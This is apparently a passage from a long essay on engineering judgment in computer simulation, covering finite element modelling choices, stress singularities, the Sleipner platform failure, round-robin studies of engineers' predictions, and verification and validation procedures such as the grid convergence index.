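The analyst also chooses a type of element for each part. Beam elements reduce a girder to a line, shell elements reduce a plate to a surface, and solid elements fill the whole volume with small blocks. Solid elements can be a poor choice, even though they look the most realistic. COMSOL's *Singularities in Finite Element Models* (2015), a guide from a simulation software company, says they seldom help with fatigue in welds. The shape of a weld varies along its length and between supposedly identical items, so the exact shape that a detailed model needs is unknown.

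Simple elements can leave out important behavior. MacLeod's *Curriculum development* describes a truss, a girder made of straight bars, that sagged mainly because its diagonals and posts stretched and shortened. An analyst who modeled that truss as a single line that could only bend would miss most of the sag.

Supports cause similar trouble, as the beam with hinged or fixed ends showed. Andrew Rolland, a former student of MacLeod's, describes one case in comments that MacLeod published alongside a review by Dickson (2005). Another firm's analysis of a long-span roof showed very large bending moments at the tops of the columns. Rolland checked the survey drawings and photographs and found that each truss rested on a pin at one end and a roller at the other, so it could not pass any bending to the columns. For supports that are neither free nor rigid, COMSOL suggests using springs or including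 some of the supporting structure in the model.

The choice of material law can matter more than a fine mesh. In the same comments, Andrew Weir, a director at the engineering firm Expedition, complains of engineers who divide a concrete floor into 100 mm squares to get a better answer, but apply a standard load to the whole floor, take the stiffness of the concrete from a design code and ignore the cracking that makes a real floor more flexible. A finer mesh reduces the numerical error in the solution but does not correct these assumptions.

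In CFD the analyst faces a comparable choice of turbulence model. The widely used k-epsilon model tracks the energy in the eddies and how fast it dies away, and uses both to calculate extra friction within the fluid. It works reasonably well in pipes and ducts, but along a curved surface it tends to keep the flow attached after a real flow would have separated, so it can predict too much lift for a wing that has stalled. Many versions also use a formula for the thin layer next to a wall that holds only if the first mesh cell extends beyond the slowest part of that layer. Refining the mesh there without changing the wall treatment can therefore make the answer worse.

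Where the analyst makes no choice, the software applies its default. The structural engineer Angelina Stasulis warns in STRUCTURE magazine that selecting a building code in a program only selects which version of certain equations it uses, and does not make it carry out every check in the code. She also asks whether a program accounts for the bracing at each floor when a column runs through several storeys. The load at which a slender column buckles falls with the square of its unbraced length, so a program that treats two storeys as one unbraced length calculates a quarter of the true strength, which wastes steel. The designers of the Hartford roof made the opposite mistake with some members, which is dangerous because it overestimates their strength.

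### A corner that never settles

At a perfectly sharp internal corner, such as the corner of a square hole in a plate, the theoretical elastic stress is infinite, so the computed peak stress keeps rising as the mesh is refined. Most guides tell beginners to refine the mesh until the answer stops changing, which doesn't work for the peak stress at such a corner.

Near the corner, stress varies as r^(λ−1), where r is the distance from the corner and λ depends on the corner's angle. *Experimental Study on Fracture Behavior of Adhesive-Bonded Structure with V-notch* gives the equation for λ. For a right angle it reduces to sin(3πλ/2) = λ, whose solution is about 0.5445, so the stress grows as 1/r^0.4555. The load only changes a constant that multiplies this expression, as *Efficient recovery-based error estimation for the smoothed finite element method* (2012) explains.

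A mesh cannot give a stress at r = 0. The nearest point where it gives one is a fixed fraction of an element away, so each halving of the element size halves that distance and raises the computed peak by a factor of 2^0.4555, or 1.37. After ten halvings the peak is more than 23 times its original value, although the part and its load have not changed.

*Stress Concentration or Singularity* (Sun, 2019) gives an example where the ordinary bending formula yields a stress of 22.5 ksi (thousand pounds per square inch). The last column of the table shows each peak stress multiplied by the element size to the power 0.4555, assuming a right-angled corner.

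| Smallest element | Peak stress | Displacement | Peak × size^0.4555 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 in | 27.2 ksi | 0.235 in | 27.2 |
| 0.1 in | 68.1 ksi | 0.236 in | 23.9 |
| 0.05 in | 91.4 ksi | 0.237 in | 23.4 |

The last halving of the element size raised the peak stress by 34%, close to the theoretical figure. The displacement hardly changed, because the tiny region around the corner contributes very little to the movement of the whole part.

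The example could mislead a beginner in two ways. The coarsest mesh gives a peak stress near the hand formula's 22.5 ksi, so they may conclude that the coarse mesh was right and that refining it made the answer worse. Sun also plots the peak against the number of nodes, and the curve appears to level off, which a beginner may mistake for convergence. The curve looks flatter because each halving of the element size requires several times as many nodes, which spreads the same percentage rise over a longer stretch of the axis.

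An experienced analyst asks whether the real part has the sharp corner shown in the model. Real corners are seldom perfectly sharp, and COMSOL points out that analysts often create sharp ones by leaving out small roundings, or fillets, to keep the model small. If the load is steady and the metal can yield, a little of it yields at the corner and the surrounding metal takes up the stress. Many design standards accept this, so the analyst can ignore the peak and look at the stress further away. In COMSOL's example, a 2 m by 1 m plate with a 0.2 m square hole, the peak stress varied by a factor of two over five meshes, but the stress 5 cm from the hole was virtually unchanged.

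Repeated loads, however, can start a crack at the corner and make it grow, which is why airliners have rounded windows although square ones are safe in houses. Under such loads, the analyst has to model the fillet accurately and mesh it finely. In an example from Digital Engineering 24/7, the peak stress at a fillet with a one-inch radius settled at 65,600 pounds per square inch with about ten elements along the curve. The highest stress in its mesh study was 220,213 pounds per square inch. If a fine mesh of the whole part would be too large, the analyst can build a small, detailed model of the corner and set the displacements at its edges from a coarse model of the whole part.

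Rules of thumb help here only if the analyst understands them. Another COMSOL guide, *How to Identify and Resolve Singularities in the Model when Meshing*, says that the stress settles about two or three elements away from the corner. This is sound advice for a given mesh. But if the analyst refines the mesh and again reads the stress three elements away, the new point is closer to the corner, and the stress rises by about 37%, as the peak did. To avoid this, the analyst has to fix the distance in millimetres, and the right distance depends on how the part might fail.

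Engineers can also use the mesh-dependent peak. *Residual Notch Stress Intensity Factors in Welded Joints* describes a method that measures how severely the load stresses the corner by multiplying the peak by a calibrated constant and by the element size raised to the power 1−λ. The last column of the table shows why this works, as the product changes by only about 2% between the two finer meshes while the peak rises by a third.

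Henrik Sönnerlind of COMSOL had to explain absurdly high stress peaks to customers when he was a structural consultant. He gives the example of a requirement that stress must nowhere exceed 70% of the yield stress, the level at which the metal starts to deform permanently. This requirement is almost meaningless at a sharp corner, because an analyst can make the same design pass with a coarse mesh or fail with a fine one.

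A mesh can also be too coarse, as it was in the design of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform whose concrete base sank in a fjord in August 1991. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, reports that the model underestimated the shear in some internal walls by about 45%. Shear is the force that tends to slice through a wall near its supports. The steel reinforcement there was inadequate, and a wall failed as engineers lowered the base in the water to fit the deck. Nobody was hurt, but the loss was about $700 million.

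### Whether this is the old judgment

Some of what an analyst needs to know is new. An engineer who worked only with a slide rule never had to interpret an infinite stress at a corner, because the bending formula does not produce one. Analysts also need to know how an element or a wall formula can give wrong results. This is knowledge of the numerical method, and handbooks can teach much of it.

Sleipner also required basic statics, which predates computer simulation. The water pressed evenly on the wall, so each end had to carry half the load, as in the evenly loaded beam. NAFEMS points out that this one-line calculation gives the shear exactly. The nodal forces in even its coarse model gave the correct shear, because they have to balance the load. NAFEMS's engineers got a value 48% too low when they calculated the shear from the stresses inside elements distorted like those in the original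 model.

Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, argues from interviews and internal reports that the design team made no error by the standards of its day. The team had discussed its distorted elements. The distortions in these walls were 13 and 26 degrees, and a software handbook accepted up to 45. An earlier platform had used similar elements, and outside reviewers let these pass. Wackers makes a good case that the engineers were conscientious about the mesh. This makes Sleipner a warning for supporters of the relocation claim, because the team exercised the new kind of judgment and still missed something it could have found by calculating half the load on a wall. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, a 1997 conference paper, accordingly called for renewed teaching of basic structural mechanics.

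The old methods had limits too. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, found that the strength formula in the Norwegian concrete code predicted failure under 120 metres of water, whereas the wall failed at about 65. An engineer who had calculated the shear correctly might therefore still have approved the wall. Their own computer model, which better described how reinforced concrete behaves, predicted failure at 62 metres. Even so, the designers of the replacement platform went back to the slide-rule methods of twenty years earlier, because correcting the software would have taken too long. They had designed the whole structure by hand, and most of it was built, before the new computer results arrived.

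Stasulis thinks engineers should know how they would do a task by hand before they give it to software, though she doesn't want a return to moment distribution. She advises them to model a single beam and then a frame on four posts, check both by hand, and only then move on to a building.

MacLeod, in *Basic principles*, agrees that an analyst has to understand the real structure, because validating a model means comparing its behaviour with that of the structure. But he rejects the usual view that engineers gain this understanding by doing calculations. He thinks they learn more by questioning a model, changing it and explaining results that surprise them. He showed a class the deflected shape of his truss, which sagged in a V, and most of the students thought it was wrong because bent objects usually curve. Their intuition was sensible, but it came from beams. They learned from MacLeod's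 explanation of what the diagonals were doing.

Some of his former students support him. Matthew Petticrew, an associate at the engineering firm Ramboll, says that checking computer models critically teaches more about structures than repeating hand calculations by rote. Graeme Quinn, then in his fifth year at Strathclyde, wrote that a student can do well in a conventional exam without understanding the problem. He wanted students to calculate a simple beam by hand and then model it, much as Stasulis recommends. MacLeod chose which comments to publish, so they show what the method can do for students who liked it.

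In exams, MacLeod gave third-year students a frame, a model of it and the computer's results, and asked them to validate the model and verify the results. They had checklists for both tasks and had seen model answers to earlier papers, but he changed the material, the supports or the loading from those papers. About half the class struggled to identify the differences and tended to give the previous year's answers. MacLeod thought they should have failed, but he couldn't fail half a class, so he adjusted the difficulty of the paper. The checklists did not make up for what these students lacked, which supports the view that setting up a model takes more than following a procedure. The results don't show whether hand calculation would have served the students better, since he had no comparison group.

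He does not think experience with the older methods is enough either. He says most engineers, including some senior engineers in charge of complex projects, do not use the modelling process well, though he gives no figures. Dickson, a former chairman of the engineering firm Buro Happold, thinks hand calculation works well for conventional structures, as a starting point or a check. For structures with many alternative load paths, he found it useful to compare simplified calculations with physical models as well. His firm builds more complex computer models as its understanding grows, so for him the model is partly a way of acquiring judgment.

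MacLeod and Stasulis differ mainly over the order of learning, and neither offers measurements comparing engineers trained in the two ways. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Using qualitative analysis methods* recommends using Brohn's sketching exercises, computer sessions and MacLeod's book together.

The argument that running many variants teaches behaviour faster than hand calculation also depends on engineers running them. Nerenst and colleagues write that companies mostly simulate only the nominal design, often late in development. They interviewed lead engineers at five large companies and found obstacles including a lack of practical guidance on which variants to choose and computer drawings that handle changes in dimensions poorly.

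For the canister, they did run variants, changing seven dimensions over 64 simulations. They fitted a simple formula to the results and used it to estimate the seal for 100,000 random combinations. An engineer could learn from this which dimensions affect the seal most, probably faster than by any hand method. But all 64 simulations used the same friction coefficient, fixed cap and 10-degree slice, so comparing the runs would not have revealed an error in the friction value.

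## How far apart engineers land on the same problem

MacLeod gave no figures for his view that most engineers use the modelling process badly. Researchers can get figures by running a round robin, in which they give many engineers the same problem and compare their answers. In a blind round robin, the organisers also measure the real answer and keep it secret until everyone has submitted a prediction.

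The measurement matters because engineers can agree and still be wrong. The designers of Sleipner and their outside reviewers all accepted the distorted elements, and the platform sank. A round robin without a measurement shows how much engineers' choices affect the result, but not who chose well. The relocation claim needs evidence on both points, because it predicts that engineers will disagree and that those with relevant experience will give better answers.

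### One column and sixteen engineers

In *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings*, Fröderberg and Thelandersson (2015) asked 16 Swedish structural engineers to check the structure of a five-storey concrete building, work out the loads on it and calculate the forces that keep it stable. Although the task was fairly well defined, the highest answer for the load on one column was three times the lowest. The answers for the stabilizing forces varied even more.

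An engineer can work out a column load without a simulation by deciding how much of each floor the column supports, multiplying that area by the weight per square metre and adding up the floors. Two careful engineers can still get different answers. Suppose a floor slab rests on three parallel beams, one at each edge and one in the middle. The middle beam carries half the load if the slab is in two separate pieces, and five eighths, or 25% more, if it is one continuous piece. If that beam also runs in one piece over three columns, the middle column's share rises by another 25%. An engineer who treats both slab and beam as continuous therefore gets a column load about 56% higher than one who treats both as separate pieces, for the same building and weights. If their answers differed threefold, a factor of almost two would remain, and it would have to come from different assumptions about the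 loads or from mistakes.

Fröderberg and Thelandersson made a similar division. They called the variation that comes from the engineer "Engineering Modeling Uncertainty", split it into one part for the structural model and another for the loads, and concluded that it has a large effect on safety. The steel member with an average strength of 380 newtons per square millimetre and an average stress of 230 shows why. Suppose the true load is the geometric midpoint between the lowest and highest answers, which is √3, or 1.73, times the lowest. If the designer used the lowest answer, the average stress would really be 398, and the member would be more likely to fail than to stand.

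The study could not show which engineers were wrong, because nobody measured the load in a real column. It does show that engineers differ widely on a task older than the computer. Some of the 16 may have used software, but engineers with slide rules also had to decide how a floor shares its weight among the columns. The researchers recommend that engineers write down all their assumptions, even those that seem obvious. This would help a reviewer notice a mistaken assumption, unless the reviewer shares it.

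### One program and nine users

When engineers simulate the same thing with different programs, their results may differ because of the programs or because of the people. *A Round Robin of Fire Modelling for Performance Based Design* (Johansson, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) reduced this ambiguity by having everyone use one program. Nine people from eight Swedish fire consultancies simulated two fires with the Fire Dynamics Simulator, a computational fluid dynamics program that calculates how smoke and heat spread. The organisers clearly specified the layout of the building and how fast each fire released heat.

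The participants still differed significantly on when the sprinklers would start and how much time people would have to escape safely. The instructions presumably left them to choose the mesh, the sprinkler settings and the amount of smoke that counts as dangerous. These choices matter because a designer compares the time available for escape with the time people need. If people need four minutes, a consultant who calculates that they have five will approve the design, while one who calculates three will ask for another exit.

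Johansson and colleagues accept that some variation is unavoidable, since engineers can model a fire differently without any of them being wrong. But they attribute part of the variation to questionable choices, which they think made the safety design less reliable. This is the clearest evidence that the variation comes from people and not only from software, although nine people are too few to show how often consultants make such choices. A round robin on concrete columns, *Round-Robin Modelling of the Load-bearing Capacity of Slender Columns*, also describes the user's influence as intrinsic to finite element analysis when the material behaves nonlinearly.

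### A nozzle with a known answer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, wanted to know how far it could rely on simulations of devices that carry blood. It ran two blind studies that anyone could join, and Malinauskas et al. (2017) summarise both. The first used a nozzle in which a tube 12 mm wide narrows through a cone to a throat 4 mm wide, then suddenly widens again. Twenty-eight groups submitted simulations. Three laboratories measured the flow in transparent models by photographing tiny laser-lit particles in the liquid.

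According to Malinauskas et al., the groups predicted the speed along the centre of the inlet and throat reasonably well, but many made large errors after the sudden widening, where part of the liquid separates from the main jet and swirls backwards. *Fluid–Structure Interaction Analyses of Biological Systems Using Smoothed-Particle Hydrodynamics*, which also reviews the study, reports considerable scatter in the throat as well.

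The organisers traced one of the main errors to the choice of turbulence model. In several cases the flow in the inlet and throat was laminar, moving in smooth layers without eddies, but participants had applied a turbulence model to it. In a long pipe, the liquid at the centre moves at twice the average speed when the flow is laminar, but only about 1.25 times the average when it is turbulent, because eddies even out the speeds. A turbulence model therefore tends to underestimate the speed at the centre of a laminar flow.

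A rough estimate could have warned them. Engineers predict whether a flow will be turbulent from its Reynolds number, which is density times speed times diameter, divided by viscosity. Flow in a pipe usually stays laminar below about 2,000. The FDA's five cases had Reynolds numbers from 500 to 6,500 in the throat. The inlet is three times as wide, so the average speed there is a ninth as high and the Reynolds number a third as high, or about 170 to 2,200. The inlet flow was laminar, or close to it, in every case. Peck wanted engineers to do this kind of calculation before any complex analysis.

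The participants were not entirely to blame, though. Flow could be laminar in one part of the nozzle and turbulent in another, and common turbulence models handle the change poorly. The organisers concluded that engineers need better models for this kind of flow. An experienced user would have known that the available models were unreliable here, but could not have fixed them.

### Experts and beginners

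Participants in the nozzle study also rated their own experience with CFD. Seven called themselves experts, 11 intermediate and nine beginners. *Fluid–Structure Interaction Analyses* reports that these ratings did not match how well people predicted the speed along the centre of the nozzle. Some experts' predictions were far from the measurements, and some beginners' were close.

Some beginners would do better than some experts even if expertise helped a great deal, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems against the relocation claim, which predicts that experience helps. If the experts were more accurate on average by one standard deviation, which is a large advantage, a beginner picked at random would still beat an expert picked at random about 24% of the time. That is about 15 of the 63 possible pairs of seven experts and nine beginners. The reported comparison is also qualitative,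 so it can't rule out a moderate advantage for the experts.

A self-rating is also a poor measure of judgment. Hanson's students became much better at picking reasonable answers without feeling more able. Someone who has spent twenty years simulating aircraft may fairly claim to be a CFD expert and still choose a turbulence model out of habit, because the airflow around an airliner is mostly turbulent. The study's organisers concluded instead that training and experience are essential for accurate simulation, noting that some participants had made elementary errors. They may well be right, but to show it they would need to record what people had worked on as well as how they rated themselves.

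### A pump with many right answers to miss

The FDA's second study used a blood pump with a four-bladed rotor 52 mm across. *Results of the Interlaboratory Computational Fluid Dynamics Study* (Ponnaluri, Hariharan and colleagues, 2022) compared 24 submissions from 23 participants with the measurements. The participants knew the shape of the pump, the properties of the blood and the flow measured in the inlet tube, and chose everything else themselves. For six combinations of rotor speed and flow rate, they predicted how much the pump raises the pressure, how fast the blood moves inside it and how many red blood cells it destroys.

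Ten submissions predicted the pressure rise correctly in all six cases, where correct means within two standard deviations of the average measurement. None of the ten also predicted the speeds to within 20% everywhere. Only eight submissions predicted blood damage, and one of them did so correctly in every case.

Judging the engineers by their blood damage predictions alone would have favored the wrong submission. The one that predicted blood damage correctly got the pressure rise wrong in all six cases and often got the speeds wrong too. Blood damage depends on how the liquid moves, so there is no good reason to expect a model that gets the motion wrong to get the damage right. Ponnaluri and colleagues suspect a lucky choice of constants.

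Most participants predicted blood damage with a formula usually written as D = C·tᵃ·τᵇ, where t is the time a cell spends under stress and τ is the stress. Their answers varied so much because researchers fit the constants C, a and b to experiments, and different experiments give very different values. Five other participants made 30 predictions of the absolute damage. Only eight fell within one standard deviation of the measured average, and many were wrong by a factor of ten or more. One standard deviation was a generous margin because the measurements varied a lot. In the worst case, it was larger than the average, so even a prediction of no damage would have passed.

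Participants did much better at predicting how damage in one case compared with damage in another. Of 25 such predictions by one group of five, 20 fell within one standard deviation. Dividing the predicted damage in one case by that in another cancels C, so an error in C doesn't affect the ratio. An engineer who knows this can use the formula to choose between two designs but will not rely on it to judge whether either is safe.

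Commercial programs generally do not include a blood damage formula, so users had to add their own. The software calculates pressure directly, and most pressure predictions were close to the measurements. Predictions varied most where users had to supply the most themselves, as we would expect if the relocation claim were true. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that nobody yet has a reliable formula for blood damage.

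### Errors that the organisers removed

Some submissions contained errors much cruder than a poor choice of constants. For three participants, the researchers left out a pressure result as a probable reporting error, such as a negative pressure rise, which would mean the pump lowered the pressure. Several participants sent speeds for the wrong rotor position, although the instructions specified the position. Malinauskas et al. add that three of the eight submissions on blood damage gave absolute figures that did not match their own relative figures.

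The researchers had good reason to exclude these results, because they wanted to test CFD and not the participants' paperwork. But these results are among the most telling in the study on the question of judgment. A pump that lowers the pressure cannot be right, and the participant could have seen this from the sign of the number. The participants could have caught the mismatched damage figures by dividing one of their own numbers by another. Hanson recommended comparisons of this sort.

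Because of these errors, the published results vary less than the ones people submitted. The study cannot show how often engineers would make such slips at work, where the result matters more and a colleague may check it. The FDA's open invitation also attracted people who would never prepare a safety case for a real pump, including the self-rated beginners in the nozzle study.

### The same settings and different answers

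Ponnaluri and colleagues also looked for the choices that made predictions accurate, and a finer mesh was not one of them. The meshes ranged from about half a million to 76.5 million cells, and the submission with the finest mesh was not among the ten that got the pressure right. The researchers warn that this doesn't show the mesh is unimportant, because many other things varied at the same time. The five best submissions used three different turbulence models. Three of those submissions treated the rotor as stationary, and two let it turn.

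Some choices did have a consistent effect. Fourteen of the 24 submissions used the method that needs less computing, which freezes the rotor in one position and accounts for its motion mathematically. When the pump ran slowly at a high flow rate, the measurements showed fast-moving blood reaching the outer wall. Every submission with a turning rotor predicted this, and none with a frozen rotor did. Averaging the frozen-rotor predictions would not have corrected the error, since they all shared it. A second engineer can therefore catch this kind of error only by making different assumptions.

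According to the published settings, eight submissions used the same turbulence model, tetrahedral cells (pyramids with a triangular base) and a frozen rotor, but only five got the pressure right in all six cases. The researchers also published speed errors for four of those five. The table shows these errors in the pump's widening outlet, where the flow is hardest to predict. Each figure is the typical gap (the root mean square) between the computed and measured speeds, as a percentage of the highest measured speed there.

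| Cells in the mesh | 2.5 litres/min, 3,500 rpm | 6 litres/min, 2,500 rpm | 6 litres/min, 3,500 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 million | 23.4% | 25.3% | 28.7% |
| 10.8 million | 15.3% | 15.9% | 21.8% |
| 11.6 million | 30.6% | 21.2% | 19.4% |
| 18.5 million | 33.8% | 27.0% | 26.3% |

In the first case, the largest error in the table is more than twice the smallest, although all four submissions used the same main settings. Eight of the ten submissions that got the pressure right have a published speed error for that case. Across all their settings, those errors ranged from 12% to 34%, so the four in the table cover most of the range. The order of the four also changed between cases, and the submission with 11.6 million cells went from third in the first to best in the last.

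The remaining differences could come from the software, since the participants used at least eight programs. They could also come from choices that the summary of settings doesn't record, such as how the user arranged the cells or described the flow at the inlet. Ponnaluri and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't separate these explanations. To do so, researchers would have to ask the same people to solve the problem in several programs and see whether the answers varied with the program or with the person.

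One participant came close to a small experiment of this kind by submitting two versions with the same mesh and turbulence model, one with the rotor frozen and one with it turning. Only the frozen version is among the ten that got the pressure right. The turning version was therefore less accurate for pressure, even though it is more realistic and freezing the rotor leaves out part of the flow. An engineer who only wants to know the pressure might reasonably choose the frozen version because it takes less computation, but would have to know that it is unsafe to rely on for other questions.

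### Whether engineers used to agree more

All this supports the first half of the relocation claim. The programs did not determine the answers, since people with the same drawings and similar settings disagreed. The claim that experience brings people closer to the measurement remains unproven, because the only evidence is self-ratings from the nozzle study.

The erosion claim is harder to assess because it is about change. It would gain support if engineers who calculated by hand had agreed more closely, or come closer to the truth, on similar problems. We can't tell whether the threefold range in Fröderberg and Thelandersson's column load reflects a decline, because nobody knows what 16 Swedish engineers would have answered in 1965. Nobody can compare the FDA's participants with engineers who used slide rules either, because they could not have calculated the flow through such a pump in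 any detail.

Bürge and Schneider's *Variability in Professional Design* (1994) describes how results varied when 32 experienced structural engineers analysed a relatively simple, well-defined structure and worked out its steel reinforcement. These engineers had presumably begun work before about 1990, when, by Hanson's reckoning, personal computers reached design offices. Their results varied enough to merit an article, which suggests that simulation is not the only cause of disagreement. The results can't be compared directly with those of 2015, because calculating reinforcement for one structure and a column load in another may differ in difficulty.

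Researchers could give the 1994 problem to engineers today, because Bürge and Schneider published its definition and the mechanics of reinforced concrete have not changed. The new group would need about as many years in practice as the original one, and the researchers would have to allow for changes in the design codes. With 32 engineers in each group, the standard deviation of the answers would have to be about 40% larger than in 1994 to stand out clearly from chance, so the comparison would detect only a large decline.

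A narrower spread would not prove that today's engineers have better judgment. If most of them accepted their program's default assumptions about the supports, their answers could agree more closely than those of 1994 because fewer of them had thought about the supports. The researchers would therefore also have to ask each engineer which assumptions they made and why, and include a structure for which the defaults are wrong.

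## Rules for showing that a simulation can be trusted

Engineers usually have to decide whether to rely on a simulation before anyone has built the object it models, so they can't compare every prediction with a measurement as the organisers of a blind round robin can. Professional societies and government agencies have written procedures for this decision that combine verification, validation and an estimate of how far off the answer could be. If anyone could get a dependable answer by following these procedures, simulation would need much less judgment than the relocation claim implies.

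### Checking the program and the calculation

Verification checks whether the computer solved the chosen equations correctly. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, distinguished checking a program from checking a single calculation made with it. For programs he favoured the method of manufactured solutions, in which the tester picks an answer and then works out which problem it solves.

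To test a program that solves u″ = f, where u is the temperature along a rod and f depends on the heat supplied at each point, the tester can choose u = sin(πx) and differentiate it twice to get f = −π² sin(πx). The tester then gives that f to the program and compares the output with the sine curve. Many programs use second-order methods, whose error should shrink with the square of the cell size, so halving the cell size should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves, the program probably contains a mistake.

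A software company can run such tests once for each version of its program. The user still has to check every new calculation, because the numerical error also depends on the mesh and the problem.

### A drag coefficient on three meshes

The usual check on a calculation is to repeat it on finer meshes. For example, an engineer might compute a wing's drag coefficient on three meshes, halving the cell width each time. The drag coefficient measures air resistance in a way that allows comparison between wings of different sizes and speeds.

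| Mesh | Relative cell width | Drag coefficient | Change from the coarser mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4 | 0.0300 | |
| Medium | 2 | 0.0285 | −0.0015 |
| Fine | 1 | 0.0281 | −0.0004 |

The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* shows how to estimate the order of convergence, p, from such results. The method assumes that the numerical error equals C·hᵖ, where h is the cell width and C is a constant. The ratio of the two changes then equals 2ᵖ. Here the ratio is 0.0015/0.0004 = 3.75, so p = ln 3.75/ln 2, or about 1.9. Boundary conditions and uneven meshes usually reduce the order below its theoretical value, so 1.9 is reassuring for a second-order program.

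Since each halving of the mesh spacing divides the error by 3.75, the engineer can estimate the answer on an infinitely fine mesh. The remaining correction is (0.0281 − 0.0285)/(3.75 − 1) = −0.000145, which gives a drag coefficient of about 0.0280. Roache's grid convergence index turns this correction into a margin of error by dividing its size by the fine-mesh result and multiplying by a safety factor of 1.25, which gives 1.25 × 0.000145/0.0281, or about 0.65%. The recommended safety factor is 3 when the engineer has only two meshes and must assume the order of convergence.

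The index allows for the size of the step between meshes, which guards against the common mistake of calling an answer converged because it barely changes between two similar meshes. If the engineer had compared the fine mesh with one whose cells were only 10% wider, the drag would have changed by about 0.1%, but the error would still have been about 0.5% and the index would still have been 0.65%.

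Parts of the procedure rest on experience. Halving the cell width in three dimensions multiplies the number of cells by eight, so engineers often prefer to refine the grid in smaller steps. The NPARC Alliance accepts a refinement factor as small as 1.1. *Grid Convergence Index (GCI) calculator*, from the simulation company Volupe, recommends a factor above 1.3, a figure it says comes from experience rather than a derivation.

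One recommended check can hardly fail. The NPARC Alliance advises engineers to compute the index for both pairs of meshes and confirm that the coarser pair's index is 2ᵖ times the finer pair's, as it should be if the meshes are fine enough for the error formula to hold. The coarser pair's index divided by 2ᵖ times the finer pair's is 0.986 for the wing and 1.002 for the NPARC Alliance's own example, an air inlet. But when p is calculated from the same three results, this ratio simplifies to the fine-mesh result divided by the medium-mesh result, so it is close to 1 whenever those two results are similar.

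Suppose the fine mesh had given 0.0271. The drag would still be falling almost as fast as before, p would be 0.1, and the extrapolated coefficient would be an absurd 0.0075. The index itself would be about 90%, which would reveal the problem, but the check would still give 0.95, so an engineer who relied on the check alone would miss it.

The same formula also shows when the peak stress at a sharp corner will never converge. Halving the element size raises the peak by a factor of 1.37 each time, which gives an order of about −0.46. A negative order means that the results move further apart as the mesh is refined.

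### A precise answer to the wrong equations

The 0.65% covers only the numerical error in solving the equations the engineer chose. If the turbulence model is wrong for this wing, refining the mesh won't remove that error. In *Grid Convergence for Turbulent Flows* (2015), Diskin, Thomas and colleagues ran three widely used flow programs with the same turbulence model on families of increasingly fine meshes. The programs appeared to converge to the same solution for the flow around a standard wing section. This is strong evidence that they solve the model's equations correctly, but it doesn't show that those equations describe real air accurately.

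Showing that a simulation matches reality requires validation, which means comparing it with measurement. Suppose a wind tunnel gives a drag coefficient of 0.0310. The fine mesh's result of 0.0281 is about 9% too low, and the coarse mesh's 0.0300 is the closest of the three. An engineer who chose the mesh that best matched the measurement would therefore choose the one with the largest numerical error. It matches best because that error happens to cancel part of the turbulence model's error. On another wing, the two errors might add up instead.

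V&V 20, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard for simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer, compares this kind of difference with a combined uncertainty. This is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numerical, input and measurement uncertainties. If these are 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0005, the combined uncertainty is about 0.0006. The difference of 0.0029 is nearly five times as large, so there must be an error in the model itself.

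However, if the wind tunnel were accurate only to 0.0030, the combined uncertainty would also be about 0.0030, and the same simulation would agree with the measurement. A more uncertain measurement therefore makes it easier for a model to pass, as happened with blood damage in the FDA's pump study.

### Random variation and lack of knowledge

The third procedure estimates how uncertain inputs affect the answer. Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, separate random variation from lack of knowledge. For example, the load on a floor varies from day to day, while a joint's stiffness may be fixed but unknown. They also add allowances for numerical error and for uncertainty about the model's mathematical form.

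The 10-metre beam shows why the distinction matters. Suppose its load averages 20 kN/m, with a standard deviation of 2 kN/m. The engineer draws thousands of loads at random and runs the model for each. With hinged ends, the midspan moment averages 250 kN·m with a standard deviation of 25 kN·m, so a beam that can resist 290 kN·m has about a 5% chance of being overloaded. With fixed ends, the average is 83 kN·m and the chance is practically nil. An engineer who doesn't know how the ends behave can say only that the chance lies between practically nil and about 5%. Giving each condition a probability of one half would produce a figure of about 2.7%, but the engineer would have no evidence about the joint to support it.

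The procedure accounts only for the uncertainties that somebody has listed. For example, the 64 simulations of the glass canister did not vary the friction.

### The claim that validation is impossible

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that no one can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Natural systems are never closed, they argued, so there are always influences the modeller doesn't know about, and more than one model can produce the same results. Inferring that a model is true because its prediction came true also commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In their view, a successful prediction only partially confirms a model, and models are mainly useful for exploring ideas.

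In a basic groundwater model, for example, the water levels in wells depend on the ratio of the rain that soaks in to how easily the rock lets water through. If both double, the levels stay the same but the water moves twice as fast, and a pollutant reaches a well in half the time. A model could therefore match every measured level and still be wrong by a factor of two about the arrival time, which is what people need to know. Silman's firm faced a similar difficulty at Fallingwater, where different stiffnesses could have reproduced the same sag.

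Engineers reply that they use "verification" and "validation" in a narrower sense. Verification concerns whether the computer solved the equations, which is a mathematical question. Babuška and Oden (2006) argued in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that engineers can verify simulations with a high degree of confidence, but called validation "the major bottleneck". NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". By this definition, a model is valid if it is accurate enough for a stated purpose, even if nobody has proved it true.

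Much of the dispute comes from the different meanings of validation. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists considered validation essential and others considered it impossible. But the engineers' definition doesn't remove the difficulty that Oreskes and colleagues identified. Matching the well levels validates the aquifer model for predicting levels but not for predicting when the pollutant will arrive, and somebody has to notice that these are different uses. Engineers have an advantage when they can test a part repeatedly in a laboratory, which is much closer to a closed system than an aquifer is. They lose some of that advantage once the part is in a bridge exposed to wind and uneven ground.

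### Frameworks for deciding what to check

ASME's standard for solid mechanics, V&V 10, sets out a common vocabulary and an order of work. Modellers state the intended use and the accuracy they need, verify before they validate, and test components before whole structures. V&V 20 adds a calculation for comparing simulation with experiment. For medical devices, ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, bases the amount of evidence required on how heavily a decision relies on the model and what happens if the decision is wrong.

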